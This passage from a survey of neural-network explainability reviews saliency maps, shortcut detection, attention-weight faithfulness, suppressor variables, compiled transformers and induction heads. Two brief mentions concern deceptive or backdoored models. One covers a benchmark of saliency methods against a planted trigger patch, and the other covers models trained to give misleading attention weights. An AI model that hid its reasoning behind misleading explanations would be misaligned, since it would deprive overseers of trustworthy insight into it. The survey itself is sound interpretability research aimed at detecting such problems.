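Reading maps one at a time is slow, so they also developed spectral relevance analysis to sort them. A program draws the LRP map of every photograph in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. The clustering step computes the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the maps, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The horse classifier's maps formed four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in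 upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen the tag in single maps, so the clustering only recovered it. They first found a shortcut in the deep network, however, through the clustering. That network needs square inputs, so the software padded rectangular photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they went through the maps of all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

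The horse classifier summarised local brightness patterns as a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and took a weighted sum of them. It was not a neural network. The maps located the tag, but the researchers explained why the classifier relied on it mainly from the classifier's design. It divided each picture into eight overlapping areas and kept separate numbers for each, so it could easily put a large weight on something that regularly appeared in one corner.

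In another experiment, Lapuschkin and colleagues did use relevance maps to draw a conclusion about the inside of a network. They saved 200 snapshots of a network as it learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and much later on the tunnels that good players dig through the wall. They took this as a sign that the early filters had learned to track the ball before the upper layers could use the information. Consistent with this account, a smaller network with one dense layer instead of two soon followed the ball but never focused on the tunnels. But the maps show relevance only at the input, so they cannot establish which layer tracks the ball. Gradient maps of the original network did not highlight the tunnels at all.

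### Known and unknown cues

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut by putting every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy when there was no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They compared maps from 15 methods with a mask that puts all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) to this mask of between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. With a relaxed mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. But the relaxed mask was weighted by the map of the same background without the animal, so a high score may mostly reflect how little the map changed when the animal was added. VarGrad scored highest with the relaxed mask, despite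 having the second-lowest score with the first mask.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw a model's dog breed predictions with saliency maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients maps, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the defective model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

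Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people do not know which shortcut to look for. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group, and in other versions added vertical stripes or blurred the background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network defective if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every cue and class.

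| SSIM, hand X-rays and hospital tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, defective network's map against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network's map against a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image, defective network's map against normal network's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

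The maps highlighted the tag for both the defective network and the normal one, which did not use it. On dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the mask more closely (0.76) than the defective network's did (0.71). A bright tag in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag, unless someone also edits the tag out of the image and checks whether the prediction changes.

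The last row of the table covers a person who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would give this person no reliable warning. The two networks' guided backpropagation maps were very similar. The other maps differed, but two normal networks may also have different gradient maps if they were trained separately, so a viewer could not tell what the difference meant. No map can highlight a tag that is missing from the image. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even for someone who knew about them.

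The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate models on the same five-point scale. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of the defective model was 3, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts. With no explanation, it was 4. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the cue and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

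*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

### Making the cue indispensable

In the pictures of birds and dogs, both the animal and the background predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on that data set and found that the model was highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone, or both. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be correct, even though it counts as an error when scored against the mask.

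Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each photograph a random label, and altered only those with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the hue. The bird no longer predicts anything, so a network can do better than guessing only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained in this way, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, the researchers calculated how much of the map's total fell on the altered region F:

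share(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|

Here s_i is the score of pixel i, and a correct map should have a share close to 1. SHAP had the highest average share, at 69 per cent. A random map would have had a share of about 40 per cent, because the altered regions covered 40 per cent of the picture on average.

The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. When a photograph has no watermark, its absence is the reason for the negative prediction, but nothing visible marks where it would have been. Zhou and colleagues count highlighting that region as correct. More visible alterations did not consistently receive a larger share of the attribution, except when SHAP was applied to watermarks.

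Their measure is strict, because faint scores add up over many pixels. If a watermark covers 2 per cent of the picture and its pixels score 50 times as high as the others, a person would see it on the map at once, but its share of the total score is only 100/198, or about half.

Casper and colleagues (2023) compared 16 saliency methods on a network with a planted trigger, a patch that makes it give a chosen wrong answer. They measured the average difference between each map and a mask with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only Zeiler and Fergus's method, which covers parts of the image, consistently beat a blank map.

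A blank map can have a lower error than a map that clearly highlights the trigger. If the trigger covers 4 of 100 pixels, a map of zeros has an average error of 0.04, while a map that scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.1 has an average error of 0.096. The benchmark tests how precisely a map outlines the trigger, but not whether a person would find the trigger using the map, or how the network responds to it internally.

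Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, using beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with one attention step classified more than 97 per cent of the reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent. Articles probably received so little attention because the vector at each word also carried information about the rest of the review.

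### Planted words

Saliency methods are easier to score on a planted word than on a patch of pixels, because the word either comes at the top of a method's ranking or it doesn't. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments according to one of three rules. In the simplest, the word "#0" or "#1" gives the label. In the context rule, these words give the label only if another special word is present. In the order rule, the label is 0 if "#0" comes before "#1", and 1 if it comes after.

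For the context and order rules, they also scattered single special words through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone was not a reliable cue. Networks trained with the shortcuts correctly classified at least 99.7 per cent of new texts containing them, compared with 50 per cent for networks trained on the original data.

The table gives the results for short film reviews. The first three columns of scores are for an LSTM (a recurrent network), and the last three are for BERT. Each score is the share of planted words that the method ranked first for the one-word rule, or in the top two for the other rules.

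| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, one word | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
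| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient for a word has one entry for each number in the word's vector, and the results depend heavily on how these entries are combined. On BERT, the length of the gradient vector found nearly all the planted words, while the mean of its entries, in which positive and negative values cancel, found fewer than half. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT, so a method that works on one network may fail on another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

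Some of the LSTM's low scores may not reflect errors in the maps. A method that ranks only one of the two planted words at the top scores 0.5, but that ranking could be accurate, because the tests do not prove that the LSTM used both words. Every shortcut text in the test set contains both, so under the order rule a network could get them all right by checking which planted word comes first and ignoring the second. The training data also includes planted words on their own, which discourages this strategy but does not rule it out.

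Even a map with a perfect score leaves much of the rule unknown. Under the order rule, "#0 … #1" and "#1 … #0" have opposite labels, but the ideal map highlights both words in both texts. The ideal map for the context rule also highlights two words. A developer with these maps would know which words to investigate but would have to swap or delete them to learn the rule. Bastings and colleagues write that input salience "does not reveal the logic of the model".

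### An input that only cancels noise

All these cues predict the label. A model may also rely on an input that carries no information about the label, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. The label z is 1 or −1. One input measures the label with noise η added, and the other measures only the noise:

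x1 = z + η, x2 = η

The model f(x) = x1 − x2 recovers the label exactly.

| Label z | Noise η | x1 | x2 | Output | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | (4, −3) |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | (2, −3) |

x2 is 3 in both rows, so it does not predict the label on its own. Yet its weight is as large as x1's, and in the second row gradient × input gives it the larger score. If the second input recorded the noise at a third of its strength, the model would need weights of 1 and −3, and the gradient would make x2 look three times as important as x1.

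Wilming and colleagues define an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this definition x2 should always score zero, but they show that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and simple removal tests all give it a nonzero score when the inputs share noise. (Their formula for integrated gradients wrongly contains squared inputs, but the correct score for x2 is also nonzero unless x2 equals its baseline.) *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported the same behaviour in simulations, including for LRP.

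The methods that do give x2 a score of zero also use the training data. One of them, the pattern method, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output equals z, which varies with x1 but not with x2, so only x1 gets a nonzero score.

Whether a high score for x2 is an error depends on what the map is supposed to describe. The score correctly describes the model, because setting x2 to zero in the second row raises the output from −1 to 2 and makes the prediction wrong. An engineer who trusted the pattern method might disconnect the sensor that measures x2 and ruin the model's predictions. But if x2 were the temperature of the laboratory, which disturbs a blood test, a doctor who took the score as a fact about patients might mistake warm rooms for a sign of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may have no effect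 on the target in the real world, even though it changes the model's output.

The definition by Wilming and colleagues is the wrong standard for a question about internal structure because it does not refer to the model. It would give x2 the same importance even if the model ignored x2. The gradient, (1, −1), lists all of this model's weights, but it does not show that the subtraction removes noise. A model that calculates profit as income minus costs has the same gradient, although both of its inputs are components of profit, so only the data can distinguish the two cases.

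*Scrutinizing XAI* concedes that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort maps in practice. Suppressors could easily occur in photographs, where a network might use the brightness of the background to correct for the lighting. The map would then highlight the background even though it is not a shortcut.

### Networks built to a known design

Researchers who design the data know which inputs predict the label, but a trained network need not use all of them. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises this objection to earlier benchmarks, and the objection still applies to some recent ones. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures and treats the whole shape as the correct map, although a network might recognise a triangle by one corner. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on tables with 20 inputs, only five of which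 affect the label, and calculates the correct scores from the formula that generated the labels, although the trained network may weight those five inputs differently from the formula.

*XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs its synthetic data with networks built by hand. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), set the weights of four recurrent networks by hand to solve simple tasks on strings of symbols, in one case by counting. All five attribution methods it tested produced erroneous heatmaps. Trained networks may be easier to explain, because units with hand-set weights often switch abruptly and have almost no gradient away from the switching point.

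Researchers can write a transformer's mechanism as a program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions, as an attention grid does, and another averages the values there. Calculations at a single position correspond to the feed-forward blocks. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and the paper proposes using the compiled models to test gradient-based attribution, among other methods.

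One of *Tracr*'s example programs calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It can flag each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then use an attention head to average the flags. For "x a x b", the final output is 0.5. A map that divides this output among the tokens, using a text with no "x" as the baseline, gives each "x" 0.25 and every other token 0.

A second program could flag every token that is not "x", average those flags and subtract the result from 1. Its output would match the first program's for every text, so any map made by replacing tokens and recording the output would be the same for both. But setting all the flags to zero makes the output 0 in the first transformer and 1 in the second. Gradient maps might differ, because the two transformers' outputs have to match only for real tokens, not for the values between them. Even then, someone would need to know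 both programs to tell which map belonged to which.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers are also unusual in having all-or-nothing attention and only the parts the program needs. Small changes to the input barely affect this kind of attention, so a gradient map would probably miss how the input determines which positions a head attends to. The paper draws on a collection of 86 compiled programs and also uses versions with weights more like those of trained networks.

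Trained transformers may sometimes work in a similar way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered short, readable programs from small transformers that were trained on algorithmic tasks and generalized to longer inputs. They did this by rewriting the whole network in RASP and intervening on its parts, without using saliency maps.

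### From where a cue is to how the network uses it

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends attribution for triage and debugging but says it is not enough on its own to explain the internal computation. The horse classifier fits this advice, since the map showed Lapuschkin and colleagues where to look and the edited photographs then confirmed that the tag mattered. This use of attribution works best when the cue has a definite location in the input and the person looking can recognise it as suspicious.

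It is harder to tell from a map how a network uses the cue, even if the question is only how its output depends on the cue. Suppose one network scores "horse" by the strength of the tag alone, t, and another takes the larger of the tag and the visible horse, max(h, t). With h = 2 and t = 3, both output 3. For both networks, the gradient with respect to (h, t) is (0, 1) and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (0, 3), so both maps show a bright tag and a dark horse.

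Without the tag, the max(h, t) network still outputs 2 and its map moves to the horse, while the other network outputs 0. So either the second map or the second output is enough to distinguish the two networks. But gradient maps could not show which hidden units compute max(h, t), because different units can produce the same function, as in networks A and B.

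## Experiments that change the attention weights

A network uses its attention weights to compute its output, so researchers can test an attention map by overwriting the weights and measuring how the output changes. If a classifier labeled a film review negative because it attended to "waste", moving the attention weight from "waste" to another word should change the prediction.

### Replacing the weights in recurrent classifiers

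In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the attention weights in networks with a single attention step. A recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and gives each word a vector, the attention step averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For comparison, they also trained networks whose encoder processes each word on its own. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a text.

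They first used Kendall's τ to check whether attention weights and gradients rank the words alike. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each table cell gives one figure for each of the two classes of text.

| Average τ between attention and gradient | Recurrent encoder | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
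| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |

With the recurrent encoder, attention also correlated weakly with the effect of leaving out one word at a time (τ of 0.34 and 0.33 on SST). Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words may lower τ by adding noise, but point out that the same noise should have lowered τ for the averaging encoder too.

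The mismatch may arise partly because an attention weight applies to a vector that combines information from several words, while the gradient describes the input word itself. The two rankings could therefore differ even if both were correct.

In their next experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its word vectors and replaced only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times. For one negative review in which "waste" stood out, the median change in the output was 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They found such very different weights for many texts in most of the data sets. The clearest exception was summaries of patients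 with diabetes, probably because a few words reliably indicate the diagnosis and the network needs to attend to them.

### Erasing the weights

In an independent study, Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one. They left the encoder unchanged, so the experiment tests only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies. They call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

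Their main network attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random sentence did. But erasing the highest-weight sentence changed the network's decision in only about a tenth of the documents.

A little algebra shows how a large weight can matter so little. Let y be the weighted average, v_j the vector at position j and α_j its weight. Erasing position j and rescaling the rest changes the average by

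α_j / (1 − α_j) × (y − v_j)

If v_j is close to the average, the change is small even when the weight is large. Recurrent encoders make this more likely because they can spread the same evidence over many positions. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders fits this explanation. Decisions changed after fewer erasures when the encoder mixed each word only with its near neighbours than when it was recurrent, and after fewer still when there was no encoder.

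Serrano and Smith also erased weights one at a time, in different orders, until the decision changed. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often required fewer erasures than ranking by the weights themselves. For every network with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking required fewer erasures outnumbered those where it required more by at least 1.6 to 1. This makes sense because the derivative of y with respect to α_j is v_j, so the gradient includes information about the vector's contents that the weight lacks. In the networks without an encoder, ranking by the weights worked about as well as ranking by the gradient, or better.

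### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one network could produce them all. A network computes its weights from the word vectors, and training adjusts the attention component and the other layers together. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention is meant to provide one possible explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false.

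They then tested whether the networks needed attention. On two news data sets, fixing all the attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01, so they excluded both from further tests. One of these was the baseball and hockey set, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. They also retrained the original network from eight random starting points. The attention weights were quite stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so large differences in that group are weak evidence.

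Their third test was to train a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. For each text, this adversarial network minimized

TVD(predictions) − λ × KL(attention weights)

TVD and KL measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the attention weights apart. On IMDb, one network trained this way had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace had therefore overstated how freely the weights can vary, but they were right that different weights can lead to the same predictions.

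Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to an averaging network, which sees each word without its context, and trained the rest of the network.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Averaging network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
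| Averaging network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Averaging network, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Averaging network, weights from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The averaging network performed better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights must contain information about which words matter for the task. On SST and IMDb, the averaging network performed worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights. The Anaemia dataset was the exception, perhaps because a few words determine the answer and the adversarial weights could not move far from them.

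This diagnostic measures whether the weights are useful to another network, which is different from faithfulness. On IMDb, the adversarial network that supplied the weights had an F1 score of 0.905, while the averaging network scored 0.700 with the same weights. The adversarial network presumably relied on its recurrent encoder to carry evidence to the positions it attended to. Its weights fail the diagnostic even though they correctly describe what its attention step did.

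Jain and Wallace showed that, in recurrent classifiers, a prediction often does not depend on one particular set of attention weights. Serrano and Smith showed that the size of a weight does not reliably predict the effect of removing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary and usually pick out words that help with the task. They conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation people want, plausible or faithful, and that their own adversarial networks are a reason for anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" to be cautious. Researchers have also trained models to give misleading attention weights with very little loss of accuracy.

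### Weights that make no difference in transformers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long texts, the output of a transformer's attention head does not determine its attention weights. The output is a weighted sum of one transformed value vector per token, and in BERT these vectors span at most 64 dimensions. With more than 64 tokens, some of the vectors must be weighted sums of others, so one can change the attention weights without changing the output. With more than 65 tokens, the changed weights can also stay positive and add up to one.

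A head with three tokens and one-dimensional values shows how. Let the values be 1, 2 and 3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Alternative weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2 |

The last row shows *effective attention*, the remedy that Brunner and colleagues propose, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In this example the highest score moves from the second token to the third. The scores no longer add up to one, and in general some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which produces a unique set of weights that is still a probability distribution.

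The proof establishes that some of what an attention map displays can have no effect on the network's later computation. Anyone running the network can still read the weights. But the proof does not show that the head's queries and keys could have produced the alternative weights, which is much the same objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter raised against Jain and Wallace. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the analysis overlooks part of the problem and that the weights may be more identifiable than it implies.

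BERT's raw attention peaks at the separator token in the middle layers and at punctuation in the last layers. These peaks are among its most conspicuous patterns, and both vanish in effective attention. The loss of the separator peak agrees with the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that the separator's transformed vectors are short.

Even effective attention connects positions rather than words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position. The median share was 30.6 per cent after BERT's first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one at 30 per cent of positions. A linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93 per cent of the time. It is therefore reasonable to label a position with its word, although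 a large weight on that position may also reflect information from other tokens.

### Attention sinks and spare heads

The separator is an example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. In text generators, the sink is usually the first token or the first few. Softmax may be part of the cause, because it makes each head's weights add up to one. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows in a simplified model that when a head misses the useful token, its attention must still go somewhere, so it goes to tokens that don't matter. Suppose a head has only two tokens, both useless, and each has a match score of −3. Softmax still gives each a weight of 0.5. A variant, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator and would give each about 0.05.

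Sinks can distort averages as well as single maps. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance in small language models. In the one-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, attention to a token 80 places back was about 90 per cent lower than to one 5 places back. At exactly 100 places, attention was 3.7 times as high as at 5, because some of the measurements there were of the first token.

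Whole heads can also be unnecessary. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate from English and have 48 heads in the part that reads the English sentence. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. In one English–Russian model, closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

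The remaining heads could have taken over the work of the closed heads during the extra training, so this does not prove that the closed heads had been unused. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) partly answer this objection. They removed a large percentage of heads from already trained models with little loss in performance, and reduced some layers to a single head. The plain average in attention rollout therefore probably includes many heads that hardly affect the output.

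Voita and colleagues also found that attention patterns help to identify the heads that matter. They looked for three kinds of head:

- positional heads, which give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time;
- syntactic heads, which link words in a particular grammatical relation;
- a head in the first layer that points to the rarest words in the sentence.

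In the subtitle model, the best head for linking verbs to their subjects was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always choosing the most common relative position. For linking nouns to their adjectives, the figures were 81 and 80 per cent, so position alone could account for nearly all of that head's accuracy. Pruning removed the heads with clear positional and syntactic roles last. This supports the view that they are important, but it does not confirm that the network uses them to identify grammatical relations.

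### Solving one task with different attention patterns

A simple artificial language allows a stricter test, because the right algorithm is known. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]". The next closing bracket has to match the last unmatched opening bracket. The obvious method is to keep a stack of open brackets and look at the top one, so one might expect an attention head to attend to that bracket.

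Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task without any such pattern. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, perfect prediction at every length requires the contributions of each matched pair to cancel in the second layer. If they did not cancel, inserting the same pair enough times would make its contribution outweigh the rest of the sum, and the network could no longer identify which bracket was still open.

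Equal attention to every position satisfies this condition. In the unfinished string "([]", for example, the values at the three positions could be a, b and −b. With equal weights, and ignoring the marker at the start of the string, the head's output is then (a + b − b)/3 = a/3. Later steps can rescale this vector and use its direction to detect that the round bracket is still open. The attention map is uniform and does not show the values, where the cancellation that solves the task takes place.

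Such solutions also occur in practice. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99 per cent accuracy. When Wen and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points, the average difference between attention patterns on one test string was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. The difference dropped to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, so some architectures constrain the attention patterns much more. The trained networks were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings of the lengths seen in training but much less accurate on strings about 16 times as long, which suggests that they had not learned the exact rule.

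Networks A and B had identical gradient maps because they compute the same function. Attention maps can differ between networks with nearly the same function, so they depend on how a network works inside. But one cannot tell from a difference between two maps which algorithms produced them, or even whether the algorithms differ. Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers can share an entire weight matrix and compute different functions. They criticize methods that look at one component in isolation, and write that this criticism does not contradict work on whole circuits.

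### Induction heads

The best-known success in interpreting attention patterns comes from this kind of experiment. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. The vector at "sat" therefore records that "cat" came before it, and the induction head uses that record to locate "sat".

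Olsson and colleagues identified these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, so that a head could not rely on ordinary associations between words. A head counts as an induction head only if it both attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

They then tested whether these heads explain in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. During training, the heads appeared at the same time as a sudden improvement in this measure, and changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also shifted the improvement.

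Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they switched off an attention head. They describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models made up only of attention layers. For large models, they consider it medium-strength and correlational, and say that some other change during training could explain it.

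The attention pattern was useful here because it suggested a specific mechanism. The researchers also explained how the two heads work together and tested that explanation with interventions. A heatmap of one prediction doesn't provide such an explanation or a test of it.

### Tests on large language and vision-language models

Dangal and Shakya still describe the question as contested, but newer methods often combine attention weights with other quantities. One reason is that the weights cannot be negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest score and checked whether the network became less confident. When the scores were raw attention weights, the network became more confident in 31 per cent of restaurant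 and business reviews and 40 per cent of questions about pictures. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced these figures to 2 and 6 per cent.

The gradient version has an advantage in this test because a weight multiplied by its gradient is a linear estimate of the effect of setting that weight to zero, which was one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed inputs. Still, the large improvement shows that raw weights leave out a lot.

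*Saliency-R1* makes a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The paper's own map multiplies each attention weight by the transformed value and then by the effect of that product on the logit of the next word. In the table, 100 is the model's confidence in its caption with the full image, and 0 is its confidence with a blank image.

| Captions for everyday photographs | After removing the top 30% of pixels (lower is better) | With only the top 30% of pixels (higher is better) |
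|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| *Saliency-R1* | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Raw attention did worst on both tests. The new map did about as well as AttnLRP without a backward pass, but it measures only a token's direct effect on the output, not effects that pass through later layers.

In text-only models, gradients are not always more faithful than attention. *ICE* (2026) tested both kinds of attribution on seven language models and four English data sets. It reports a win rate for each combination of model, data set and method, and calls anything below 50 per cent "anti-faithful". When the test deleted words, 18 of the 56 combinations fell below that level, most of them gradient-based. In those cases the gradient gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. Attention's win rate ranged from 44 per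 cent for GPT-2 on long film reviews to 86 per cent for Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs. These results weaken one argument from 2019, since poor agreement with the gradient counts against attention only if the gradient is reliable. In the three models compared, an attribution's win rate was unrelated to how well it matched people's highlighting.

Dangal and Shakya changed the weights directly to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help language models carry information across a clause. They added a constant to the match score of every such token before softmax, in all heads and layers. The largest constant raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens. This increase made no difference to the predictions of GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model. There were preliminary signs of harm in a larger LLaMA model, and in OPT-1.3B the gains and losses roughly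 cancelled.

The tokens themselves did matter in some models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions with line breaks usually harmed predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. That is plausible, but they confirmed the rise in attention only at short range, while some of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also applied the same constant to every head, including induction heads and heads that attend mostly to a sink token, so the experiment tests average attention and provides little evidence about any particular head.

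This finding matters for software that saves memory during text generation by discarding tokens that have received little attention so far. If a token's importance depends on what its vector contains, the software may discard tokens that the model still needs.

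## Whether highlighted features separate into components

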